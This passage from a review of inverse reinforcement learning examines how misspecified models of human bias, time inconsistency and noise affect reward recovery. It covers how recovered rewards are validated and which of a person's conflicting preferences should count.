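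The bias that Hong and colleagues call myopia is exponential discounting with a lower discount factor. It doesn't produce time inconsistency, so the corollary doesn't cover the naive gym member.

### Tests on grids and with a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues then tested how the two errors were related in practice. They built three 8-by-4 grids with walls, lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too readily. Others discounted future rewards too steeply and settled for the waypoint. The IRL method modelled the demonstrators as having neither bias. On all three grids, the error in the reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

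The task was much easier than most real ones, because the value of the goal was the only unknown part of the reward. The method searched for this value between 1 and 4, so its estimate could never be wrong by more than 2.

They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown number was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of their thrusters, and others had not finished learning to fly.

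For the human test, Hong and colleagues recorded flights by ten people and trained a program to imitate the pooled data. People tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before reaching pads off to one side. A method that assumed skilled flying could easily mistake the crash site for the target. The researchers then blended a model of a near-optimal pilot with the imitation program in varying proportions. The more the blend resembled the imitation program, the smaller the error in the recovered pad position.

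This is encouraging but limited evidence about people. The demonstrator was the program, which averages ten people's habits and may not fly like any of them. At the far end of the blend, the model and the demonstrator were the same program, so the error was almost certain to be small. In between, the model improved by including more of the demonstrator's true behaviour, which a researcher studying real people can't supply. Changes to a model of real people might fix one mistake while leaving or worsening another. The game also set the goal, so the test couldn't show whether a better model would reveal what the pilots wanted.

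### Why other theorems are gloomier

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the model leave the best policy unchanged. The Boltzmann model recovers a reward with the right best policy as long as the person takes every action at least sometimes and the best actions most often. A wrong β doesn't change the best policy either, because it only scales the reward up or down.

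The naive gym member does not meet this condition. Once she has a membership, she goes home 73% of the time, although exercising is better by her own rewards with γ = 0.9. A systematic bias can make the wrong action the most common one, whereas random mistakes can be frequent without doing so.

Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong probabilities for where actions lead. Two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a reward with similar best policies, although they had earlier presumed it would give one. They measured the difference between rewards with a distance called STARC, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically, about 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated,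 and 1 when they rank all policies in opposite orders. If the assumed discount rate differs at all from the true one, the distance between the recovered and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

For example, a commuter can go straight home, which is worth 0, or stop at a café on the way. She discounts future rewards with γ = 0.95, but the researcher assumes γ = 0.96.

| | Stopping at the café | Walking home from there | Value of the detour, γ = 0.95 | Value of the detour, γ = 0.96 |
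|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Another reward that fits | −191 | 200 | −1 | 1 |

Both rewards fit her behaviour perfectly under the assumed rate, but a machine that used the second reward with her real rate would take her straight home.

The second reward works only because two large numbers nearly cancel. If the researcher had assumed 0.951, the numbers would have to be about ten times larger. A method that favoured small rewards would return the first reward instead. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that researchers may be able to avoid the problem by ruling out some rewards in advance. If only one step carries any reward, for example, the discount rate no longer affects which policy is best. But this works only if the true reward is among those allowed, and people do have large rewards that nearly cancel, as when someone dreads exercise but greatly values her health.

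Errors about where actions lead can be just as damaging. In one of their examples, a person walks on a slippery grid, where moving right takes them straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. Suppose a straight step to the right is worth −1 and a diagonal one 2. Moving right is then worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 on average, the same as if all three steps were worth 1. On a dry grid, where moving right always takes the person straight right, the move is worth −1 under the first reward and 1 under the second.

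Skalse and Abate also proved that no continuous behavioural model guarantees an accurate reward if the observed probabilities are even slightly off. Suppose one driver gains 0.01 by turning left rather than right, and another loses 0.01. With β = 1, the first turns left 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%, and ten thousand turns would not be enough to tell them apart reliably. Skalse and Abate note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that people are unlikely to have rewards so close to zero. But requiring a minimum reward size doesn't solve the problem, because large rewards can cancel out and leave someone nearly indifferent.

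The two drivers also show how much the choice of error measure matters. Mistaking one driver's reward for the other's is a squared error of 0.0004 by Hong and colleagues' measure, but the largest possible error by STARC, the measure Skalse and Abate use, because the two rewards rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. Doubling every reward can be a large error by Hong and colleagues' measure, though STARC counts it as no error. STARC is more useful for deciding whether a machine would choose the right action, but it ignores how little the person may care which action is chosen.

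The two teams also make different assumptions about which rewards are possible. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model would identify only one reward, which excludes the commuter's alternative. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity largely unexamined. Skalse and Abate's guarantees have to hold for every reward they allow, so a single strange reward is enough to invalidate them.

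Hong and colleagues' results are probably the better guide for a researcher estimating one unknown number in an otherwise familiar reward. They are much less reassuring for someone fitting millions of parameters, as in the Google Maps project, where many rewards may fit the demonstrations equally well. The reward the method returns then depends partly on its bias toward small or simple rewards.

### When a bias reveals more than good choices would

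A bias does less harm if the researcher models it, and it can even help, as with the optimist near the hole. Random mistakes can help too. If the alternative is worth 0, a perfect chooser always takes an option worth more than 0, whereas a Boltzmann chooser takes it more often the more it is worth, so the researcher can infer how much it is worth from how often the chooser takes it.

Chan, Critch and Dragan tested this more widely in *Human irrationality*, using only simulated demonstrators. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. They tried eight biases, including optimism, short-sighted planning and an exaggerated sense of control, at various strengths. They then calculated the probability that an observer who knew the exact bias would assign to the true reward.

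With 30 recorded steps, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had at least one setting that made demonstrations more informative about the reward than perfectly rational ones, so this held for seven of the eight biases. Many other settings made inference worse. The hyperbolic demonstrator also used the same value for a state in advance and on arrival, so it generally had no earlier plan to abandon. The result therefore provides little evidence about naive choosers.

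Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulation. A driver wants to merge between two slower cars while keeping up her speed, and the observer has to work out which of four weights she puts on speed. The first result in the table comes from Bayesian inference, and the other two from a method that returns a single reward.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to the true weight | Similarity of recovered and true reward (1 = same direction) | Score from driving by the recovered reward |
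|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 94% |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 98% |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 86% |

With four equally likely weights, 25% is no better than a guess. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever her weight on speed. Drivers who planned fewer steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Even the poorly recovered reward led to fairly good driving, presumably because the best manoeuvre hardly depended on the weight. On a different road, the same error might have led to worse driving.

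The observer has to know about the bias to benefit from it. When Chan and colleagues assumed a Boltzmann chooser instead, inference became so much worse that ignoring the behaviour was sometimes better. An observer who ignores the behaviour gives each of the 64 possible rewards a probability of 1/64, but one who becomes confident in a wrong reward may give the true one a probability of only 1/1,000.

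In one of their grids, a small reward is close by and a larger one is farther away. A person who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the larger reward, so she goes to the small one. An observer who assumes she is noisily rational concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the larger one. A machine acting on that conclusion would keep bringing her the small reward.

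A rough model of the bias often prevented most of the damage. In many cases, knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, steep discounting and a short planning horizon, was often much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. But a learner needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, and nobody has such a model for real people. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but they did not test this.

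### Good predictions from the wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans argue that checking a model's predictions often fails to reveal that the model is wrong, especially when people work towards distant goals. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring tasks to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes her goal could be right every day, but if it gets small details wrong on two days, it scores 98%. A researcher who chose between them by accuracy would pick the first, and an assistant using it would find her more boring tasks.

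A more detailed test might favour the right explanation. Someone studying for an exam will probably concentrate on the chapters it covers, which someone reading for pleasure has no reason to do. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but warn that models of an underlying mechanism don't always predict better. For a long time, simple models that guessed each word from the preceding ones predicted text better than models built on grammar. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the person's goals, such as the prediction of what she does on day 100. Choosing those predictions requires some idea of her goals, which the researcher is trying to find out.

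They also show that an inference can go wrong before the behaviour is complete. Like the naive agent that had nine chances to do a task, their simulated person waited until the last day. One IRL model assumed noisy but otherwise optimal choices, and another allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After six days of waiting, the first model assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. An assistant that relied on it might have taken the task off her list three days before the deadline. When she finally did the work, the model's estimate returned roughly to its starting point, because it now attributed her choices on all nine days to noise. The model that allowed for discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

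The available data make such errors harder to catch. Companies usually have short records of many people rather than long records of a few, so they often can't tell lasting differences between people from changes in what each person does. Even long records can leave out the goals people are working toward. A website may log a student's reading every night but not the exam she passes or the job she gets afterwards.

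### Recommending what people can't resist

Online platforms face the same problem when they infer what people want from clicks and viewing time. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. In their model, the platform wants only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading behaviour rather than from chasing profit.

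Like Peysakhovich's dieter, the user in their model has an impulsive system 1 and a deliberate system 2. She looks at items one at a time. Each item is worth v̄ to system 2 on average, and takes time that would be worth W to her elsewhere. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Otherwise, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also appeals to system 1 with probability p, and when it does, she goes on to the next one automatically, so she can leave only after an item that doesn't tempt her.

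System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, system 1 keeps her there for another p/(1 − p). Her average session length and its value to system 2 are therefore

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

System 2 foresees all this, so she opens the platform only if the value is positive. Suppose v̄ is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9.

| What the platform offers | Average session | Value to system 2 |
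|---|---|---|
| No temptation (p = 0) | 10 items | 5 |
| More that she wants (q = 13/14, p = 0) | 14 items | 7 |
| More temptation (p = 0.8) | 14 items | 1 |
| Still more temptation (p = 0.9) | Stays away | 0 |

A platform that assumes people stay only as long as they want to will interpret both 14-item sessions as an improvement. In the third row, it will estimate that she gains 7 when she actually gains 1. If it keeps increasing temptation as long as sessions get longer, it will approach p = 5/6, where she looks at almost 15 items and gains almost nothing. If it then increases temptation slightly more, she will quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

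They cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy on average, and some were happier. The results fit the model, but they don't show that temptation was the cause. Users might also have misjudged how much they would enjoy the content, or kept using the platform because their friends did. The model also assumes, like Peysakhovich's, that system 2's wishes are the person's real ones.

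If the model is right, a platform needs some information besides viewing time, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount can help. It also has to treat different kinds of content differently, because playing the next video automatically saves effort when people want more but makes it harder to leave when they don't. Removing everything tempting would also be a mistake. With p = 0.8, the user in the table still gains 1 from each visit, so she would be slightly worse off without the platform.

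## Testing recovered rewards on new choices

Researchers can catch some errors in a recovered reward by using it to predict choices they left out of the fitting. Passing such a test doesn't prove that the reward is what the person wants, because a wrong reward can also predict well. The tests vary greatly in difficulty, depending on how much changes between fitting and prediction.

| Test | Baseline to beat | What limits the best possible score |
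|---|---|---|
| New choices by the same people in familiar settings | Direct imitation, or always giving the commonest answer | People choose differently on different occasions |
| Full simulated runs | Direct imitation, running unaided | One batch of a person's own runs differs from the next |
| New people | The average behaviour of everyone else | The new people's own inconsistency |
| Changed circumstances | A forecast of no change, or a trend from past changes | Sampling error in what people did afterwards |

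The easiest test is to set some trips aside, fit the reward to the rest, and count how often the model's most likely action is the one the person took. Setting aside whole trips is best, since neighbouring steps of one trip are almost the same choice. The result can be compared with direct imitation, in which a program learns from the same trips to predict actions without a reward. If direct imitation predicts better, the reward is not improving predictions in familiar settings.

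Even a perfect model will sometimes be wrong about a person who doesn't always choose the same way. Suppose she faces each choice between two options twice and picks the same option both times in a share A of cases. A model's accuracy in predicting her choices is then at most (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. If A is 0.82, no model can be right more than 90% of the time.

The researcher can also compare full simulated runs with real ones, for example by how often each kind ends in success. This test is harder because small errors build up. If the model has a 1% chance at each step of doing something no person would do, about 63% of 100-step runs will contain at least one such move.

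To test a reward on new people, the researcher has to keep all of some participants' data out of training. Randomly dividing taxi trips does not achieve this, because most drivers will have trips in both halves. Accuracy can fall substantially on new people. The networks that Thomas and colleagues trained on laboratory choices had more than twice the error on online workers' choices.

A reward should be most useful when circumstances change. The logarithm of a person's choice probabilities can serve as a reward, but it only restates her behaviour. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove that under the Boltzmann-type model this reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as each action has the same consequences as before. Suppose a commuter turns left at a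 junction on 90% of mornings because there is a café down that street. The logarithms are about −0.1 for left and −2.3 for right. If the café moved to the street on the right, this reward would still favour turning left, while a reward for reaching the café would favour turning right.

Rawat and Rust note that models of behaviour alone can predict a policy's effect if the records contain enough similar changes, but not if the policy has no close precedent. Direct imitation has this limitation.

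### Pedestrians and drivers in a simulator

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested recovered rewards on new choices and on full simulated runs. They used data from 52 people who steered a figure across busy roads within 30 seconds and 47 who drove on a three-lane highway. The road-crossing game's designed score rewarded progress and speed and penalized collisions, and the driving game's rewarded speed. Before any evaluation, Kim and colleagues set aside 8 of the 40 maps that all pedestrians had played and 4 of the drivers' 22 traffic scenarios. They fitted a separate model to each participant and tested it on that participant's attempts at the reserved maps or scenarios.

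Kim and colleagues started from adversarial IRL, which recovers a reward from a discriminator like the one Orsini and colleagues used. The standard version assumes that people plan over the whole future, but Kim and colleagues assumed that people look a limited distance ahead, which depends on the situation.

They gave each simulated participant four planners that shared one reward. In the crossing game, the planners added up the reward over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps, and each used its own learned estimate for everything later. On the highway they looked 12, 16, 20 or 24 steps ahead, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. After training, Kim and colleagues froze the reward and the planners and fitted a "router", which weights the planners according to the situation:

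P(action | state) = Σ w(h | state) · P_h(action | state)

P_h is the policy of the planner that looks h steps ahead, w is its weight, and the sum runs over the four planners. Near a car, the two short-sighted pedestrians waited 35 to 42% of the time, and the two far-sighted ones waited 22 to 25% of the time, so shifting weight to the short-sighted planners makes the simulated person more likely to wait.

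| Method | Correct actions, crossing | Correct actions, highway | Log loss, crossing | Log loss, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% | 15.67 | 4.42 |
| IRL with varying foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% | 1.58 | 1.51 |
| Direct imitation | 68.9% | 79.4% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Equal probability for all five actions | 20% | 20% | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Varying foresight raised accuracy by about ten percentage points in the crossing game and nine on the highway, but direct imitation was more accurate in both. On the highway, participants did nothing in 79.4% of the steps reserved for testing. A program that always predicted "do nothing" would therefore have matched direct imitation and beaten the new IRL method by more than seven points.

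Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. It heavily penalises confident mistakes. The new method greatly reduced such mistakes, but its log loss was barely better than the 1.61 from giving all five actions equal probability. The action it rated most likely was often the one people took, but its probabilities were poor estimates of how often people would choose a different one. Direct imitation has an advantage on this measure because it is trained to minimise log loss.

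The new method, which lets foresight vary, did better against imitation in full runs of the crossing game. People crossed successfully in 52% of the held-out attempts. Simulated pedestrians succeeded in about 60% with the new method, 79% with standard adversarial IRL and 38% with direct imitation. Imitation was still slightly closer to how often people used each action, with an average difference of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the new method.

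The success rates warrant some caution because, in training, Kim and colleagues supplemented the recovered reward with a bonus for a successful crossing and a penalty for a collision. The imitation program got neither, so the researchers had supplied part of the goal that made the IRL pedestrians more successful.

Individual success rates are also very noisy because each person had only eight reserved attempts. Kim and colleagues calculated that even a model with every participant's exact success rate would appear to be off by 12.2 points on average. The new method was off by 17.8 points and imitation by 19.0, and they decided not to interpret such gaps as differences between models. On the highway, participants overtook every car in 14.6% of attempts, so a model that never did so would be off by 14.6 points. The new method was off by 11.9 points and the standard method by 12.3.

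### A better reward or a better planner?

Most of the improvement came from the planner. In the crossing game, the rewards recovered by the two IRL methods had an average correlation of about 0.75, compared with about 0.80 to 0.85 between two training runs of the same method. On the highway, the correlations were about 0.86 between methods and 0.83 to 0.87 between runs. Changing the method therefore changed the reward only slightly more than repeating the training did in the crossing game, and about as much on the highway.

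The results from one highway training run allow a more direct comparison. The last four rows of this table all use the same reward.

| Version | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 62.4% |
| Full planning, without the standard method's extra reward-shaping term | 64.6% |
| One planner looking 12 steps ahead | 65.1% |
| Four planners with equal weights | 68.8% |
| Four planners with fitted but constant weights | 69.4% |
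| Four planners with weights that depend on the situation | 72.0% |

Accuracy rose by 9.6 points, 6.9 of them after the reward was fixed. Replacing full planning with a single 12-step planner added only half a point. Averaging four planners added much more, but averaging several imperfect predictors often helps, however they differ. A useful comparison would be to average four planners with the same long horizon. If they did nearly as well, limited foresight would explain little of the gain.

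It is also unclear how closely a planner's number of steps corresponds to human foresight. Kim and colleagues point out that if each planner's estimate of later rewards were perfect, all four would on average receive the same training signal. The number of steps controls how much a planner relies on that estimate, not whether it accounts for the distant future. The router is also fitted directly to participants' actions, much as in direct imitation.

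In the crossing game, Kim and colleagues divided situations into ten groups by the pedestrian's position and the distance to the nearest car. The recovered reward favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten groups, although people waited more often in six. The planner also chose waiting more often in four of those six, presumably because stepping forward could lead to a collision. A researcher who interpreted the reward alone as a preference for each action would conclude that these people disliked waiting even with a car beside them.

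### Foresight, anxiety and impulsivity

Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire scores. More anxious pedestrians showed less variation in foresight, with a correlation of −0.30 (p = 0.033). The correlation was −0.23 (p = 0.108) when the analysis controlled for their scores in the game.

This may not mean that anxious people adapt their foresight less. Kim and colleagues generated artificial participants whose planner weights didn't depend on the situation, fitted the router to their behaviour, and still found a correlation of −0.24. Anxious people may instead differ in which planners best match their behaviour overall. When they fitted the router only until its predictions stopped improving on withheld training data, the correlation with anxiety was just −0.08, and the log loss on the reserved maps was slightly better.

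For impulsivity, they measured how much the inferred foresight changed near a vehicle. The results below control for game score.

| | Typical change near a vehicle | Correlation of the change with impulsivity |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Shorter foresight | −0.25 (p = 0.080) |
| Highway | Longer foresight | +0.42 (p = 0.003) |

The correlations have opposite signs, but Kim and colleagues interpret both as evidence that impulsive people make the usual adjustment more strongly. That is possible, but the crossing result is weak and the highway measure is unreliable. Participants' changes in foresight correlated at only about 0.2 between training runs, so a person who seemed to adjust strongly in one run often did not in another. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the measure by changing people's foresight directly, for example through time pressure, which would be more informative than another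 questionnaire.

### What the Google Maps figure measures

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, reports a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality, measured by how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. The researchers fitted the reward to trips from one part of a two-week period and tested it on trips from the other, using 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation.

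The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, exact matches for driving rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 16%. The average overlap between the recommended and actual routes, measured as the road segments they share divided by all the segments in either, rose from 69.1% to 72.1%. Exact matches for mopeds and other two-wheelers rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of 24%, but that result comes from nine test cities because two-wheeler data were not available worldwide.

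The driving results from the same nine cities show where the improvement came from.

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, simple reward | 45.2% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, detailed reward | 50.1% |
| New IRL method, detailed reward | 50.3% |

Here a more detailed reward accounted for most of the gain. The simple reward adds up features such as travel time and road type. The detailed one also uses a neural network and a separate number for every stretch of road, giving it 360 million parameters. The new method changes the planner so that it considers many routes for the first ten steps and then assumes the traveller takes the best remaining one. This made training 70% faster than with the maximum-entropy method, but added only about 0.2 points of accuracy.

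Some of those 360 million numbers compensate for errors in the map rather than describe what travellers want. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the method gave that stretch a large positive correction. The correction improves predictions as long as the error remains. If someone fixed the map without refitting the reward, the model would probably favour the road too strongly.

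Barnes and colleagues did not compare their method with direct imitation. They argue that a policy learned by imitation would be impractical at this scale, because the correct turn at each junction depends on the destination, and there are about 200 million stretches of road. A reward can stay the same for every destination, since a route planner only has to be given the end point of the trip. Each new pair of start and end points is therefore a small test of transfer, though the roads and the two-week period stay the same.

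The comparison with travellers' routes has other limits. All the trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some matches may reflect the directions people followed rather than the roads they preferred. The comparison also lacks an estimate of how often the same traveller would repeat a route. If people often alternate between two good roads, 49.6% may be closer than it looks to the highest match rate a model could achieve.

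Barnes and colleagues trained a separate model for each region and also tested models outside their own regions, where accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to local preferences, but both the travellers and the roads were different. Testing a model on new people in its own region would help separate the two explanations.

### A school subsidy the model had never seen

The hardest test is to predict how people will respond to a new policy and then compare the prediction with the results of a randomised trial. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, did this with PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families if their children attended school. Its evaluation randomly assigned 320 of 506 rural villages to receive the programme from 1998 and the other 186 to serve as controls.

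Todd and Wolpin fitted a dynamic discrete choice model to data on the control families from 1997 and 1998 and on the other families from 1997, before payments began. In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each older child goes to school, works for pay or stays at home. The couple's reward depends on household spending, the number of children, their schooling and their time at home. The model allows for three types of family with different preferences and circumstances, and the researcher doesn't need to know which type each family is.

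No family in these data had received a subsidy, so the researchers used children's wages to estimate how families would respond to one. If a child could earn 6,000 pesos a year, sending her to school costs the family 6,000 pesos. A subsidy of 2,000 pesos reduces that cost to 4,000, so the researchers can predict the family's response from the choices of families whose children could earn only 4,000. This works if families treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of a child's earnings. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago built a model in which the two can have different effects, but they needed data from subsidised families to estimate it.

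| School attendance, ages 12 to 15 | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy villages in 1997, before payments | 62.9% | 69.5% |
| Control villages in 1998 | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Subsidy villages in 1998, predicted | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| Subsidy villages in 1998, observed | 74.4% | 76.3% |

The model predicted well, coming within one percentage point for both girls and boys. A forecast that the subsidy would do nothing, based on the control villages, would have been 7.9 points too low for girls and 3.8 points too low for boys. The observed groups had only 223 girls and 262 boys, so sampling error alone was almost three points, and such a close match was partly luck.

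The model predicted the effect of the subsidy less accurately than it predicted attendance. The trial gives three estimates of the effect, depending on whether the comparison is with the control villages, with the previous year or with both, and these range from 7.9 to 11.5 points for girls and from 3.1 to 6.8 for boys. When Todd and Wolpin ran the model with and without the subsidy for the same children, the subsidy raised predicted attendance by 11.7 points for girls and 12.1 for boys. The prediction for girls was slightly above the highest trial estimate, and the one for boys was about 1.8 times the highest estimate.

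The model still predicted boys' attendance well because a second error offset the first. The model underestimated how many boys would attend without a subsidy, predicting 68.8% in the 1998 control villages, where 72.5% attended. Comparing only final attendance would have hidden both errors. The model was also less accurate for children who had finished primary school but fallen behind, predicting attendance of 58.7% for girls and 66.7% for boys, while the observed rates were 51.5% and 58.3%.

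Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because researchers often revise a model until it fits. Todd and Wolpin describe two earlier tests with less demanding changes. In one, a model of forward-looking workers predicted the effect of a temporary retirement bonus better than a statistical model without explicit preferences. In the other, a model of career choices predicted white-collar employment at later ages better than a statistical model, but blue-collar employment worse. In the published version of the Mexican study, Wolpin and Todd (2006) again concluded that the predicted effects tracked the experimental ones.

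Recovering preferences let the researchers simulate policies that nobody had tried. In one simulation, they stopped paying for the earliest grades, which most children completed anyway, and raised the payments for later ones. At a similar cost per family, this increased the predicted gain in schooling by about a quarter. The trial supports this prediction only indirectly, because no village received that payment schedule.

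Time inconsistency matters more for another simulated policy, a bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade. The model predicts that the bonus would raise the share of children who finish by about ten percentage points. Todd and Wolpin note that this prediction depends on families being forward-looking, as the model assumes. PROGRESA paid families while their children were at school, but the bonus might be years away. Present-biased parents might respond to the regular payments much as the model predicts and still give the bonus less weight than it assumes, so the model's success in predicting the subsidy's effect is only weak evidence that it can predict the bonus's effect.

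### Measuring the distance to a known reward

When the demonstrator is a program, researchers can also compare the recovered reward directly with the true one. Subtracting one from the other can be misleading, because very different rewards can give a route the same value. With γ = 0.96, for example, the commuter's café detour was worth the same whether its two steps had rewards of 1 and 0 or −191 and 200.

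Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in 2020 to ignore such differences. It first converts each reward to a standard form. For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, the converted reward is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · m(s′) − m(s) − γ · M

Here m(s) is the average reward for a step that starts in s, with the action and next state drawn at random, and M is the average of m over randomly drawn starting states. Differences that cancel out, like those in the café detour, disappear in this conversion. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over many random steps and turns it into a distance:

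distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 if one converted reward is a positive multiple of the other, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Doubling every reward doesn't change the distance, which is also true of STARC, the related distance that Skalse and Abate used. The result depends on which states and actions the researcher samples. Because the researcher samples them independently for EPIC, it can count steps that would never occur, such as a jump from the office straight to the café, whereas STARC can take into account where actions lead.

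Both measures need a true reward, so they suit synthetic demonstrations. With human data, a researcher can only calculate the distance between two recovered rewards. If the correlation of 0.75 in the crossing game were between converted rewards, the distance would be about 0.35. This would measure how closely the two methods agree, but not whether either is right. Two methods that both ignore time inconsistency could agree perfectly while wrongly inferring that Alice prefers donuts to the café.

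Games with assigned goals don't fully solve this problem. In the tile game, a recovered reward that included the players' wish to finish quickly would be closer to what they wanted but farther from the official score.

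## Testing whether a recovered reward is what the person wants

The gym member wanted to exercise when she bought her membership, but wanted to go home when she got to the gym. Before a researcher can test whether a recovered reward matches what she wants, someone has to decide which preference counts. The main candidates are what she prefers in advance, what she prefers at the moment of choice, what all her choices agree on, and what she approves of afterwards.

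### One workout, judged at different times

Suppose she already has the membership, so its price no longer affects the decision. Exercising takes effort, and one step later she enjoys benefits worth 30. She gives anything t steps away a weight of 1/(1+t), so how much effort is worthwhile depends on when she judges the workout.

| When she judges the workout | Weight of the effort | Weight of the benefits | Worthwhile if the effort costs less than |
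|---|---|---|---|
| At the gym | 1 | 1/2 | 15 |
| One step earlier | 1/2 | 1/3 | 20 |
| Long before | Nearly equal to the benefits' | Nearly equal to the effort's | 30 |
| Afterwards, while enjoying the benefits | 1/2 | 1 | 60 |

The last row assumes that past effort is discounted at the same rate as future effort. In the original example the effort was 16, so going home was right from her point of view at the gym and wrong from all the others. A researcher who accepts only conclusions supported by both her choices in advance and her choices at the gym would say that she should exercise if the effort is below 15 and go home if it is above 30, but could not say which is right in between.

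O'Donoghue and Rabin define the advance view as that of a person in an earlier period who has nothing to decide and weighs all later periods equally. From that view, the workout is worth −16 + 30 = 14. They reject the alternative of ranking one plan above another only if the person prefers it at every moment, because that rule often leaves two plans unranked even when she prefers one of them at almost every moment. With their discount curve, the most effort she would accept for the workout is the same however far ahead she is asked. Under hyperbolic discounting, that limit is 20 one step ahead and 22.5 two steps ahead, and it approaches 30 as she is asked further ahead. A researcher who relies on advance preferences therefore has to specify how far in advance the person is asked.

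There is also a case for trusting the gym member's view at the gym. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes the argument that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is immediate and think about it too abstractly from a distance. On Sunday, the gym member can't feel how tired she will be on Tuesday. But temptation is also strongest on Tuesday. A researcher who fits a reward to everyday records without allowing for time inconsistency still largely adopts the view at the gym by default.

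Bernheim and Rangel explain that the member can't settle the matter by saying which of her two choices to respect. She would have to say so before the moment arrived, so her answer would be one more choice made from a distance. They also doubt that it helps to count how many moments favour each option. A count of how often she faces each kind of choice in daily life might favour the view she takes at the gym, but she may think most clearly in a rare situation.

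Bernheim and Rangel propose respecting a person's choices only where they don't conflict. One option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They prove that this ranking has no cycles and that it ranks more pairs of options than any other ranking that never contradicts a choice.

The standard can still settle very few comparisons. Suppose each period is a day, the present-bias factor is 0.95 and there is no other discounting. By Bernheim and Rangel's formula, a reward in 30 days is unambiguously better than one today only if it is more than 1/0.95³⁰ ≈ 4.7 times as large. For a reward in a year, the ratio is over a hundred million. The ratios grow this large because the standard counts every way of arranging the decision, including a series of daily temptations that each reduce the reward by only 5%. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with figures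 like these, the standard may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

They would narrow the gap by discarding choices that people make without understanding their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, and nobody infers that they want to be hit by a car. The naive gym member's purchase could arguably be discarded too, because she wrongly thought it would lead to exercise. Her remaining choices would not include one where she knowingly paid for a membership and went home instead of keeping her money. A researcher could then call the wasted membership a mistake without deciding whether she should have exercised.

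Bernheim and Rangel also consider counting only choices that settle a whole plan at once. In their model, the best plan is then the one the person prefers at the first moment. This is weaker support for advance preferences than it seems. The preference at the first moment decides the result because a person choosing later can't choose a different past, so no experiment can reveal whether they would have preferred one.

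Approval afterwards is better informed, because the person now knows what the effort and the benefits were like. But the effort is over by then, so in the table she would approve of a workout with an effort of 50 and benefits of 30, which few people would choose at any time beforehand. And if she went home, she never found out what she missed. Since nobody can choose the past, this standard has to rely on what people say.

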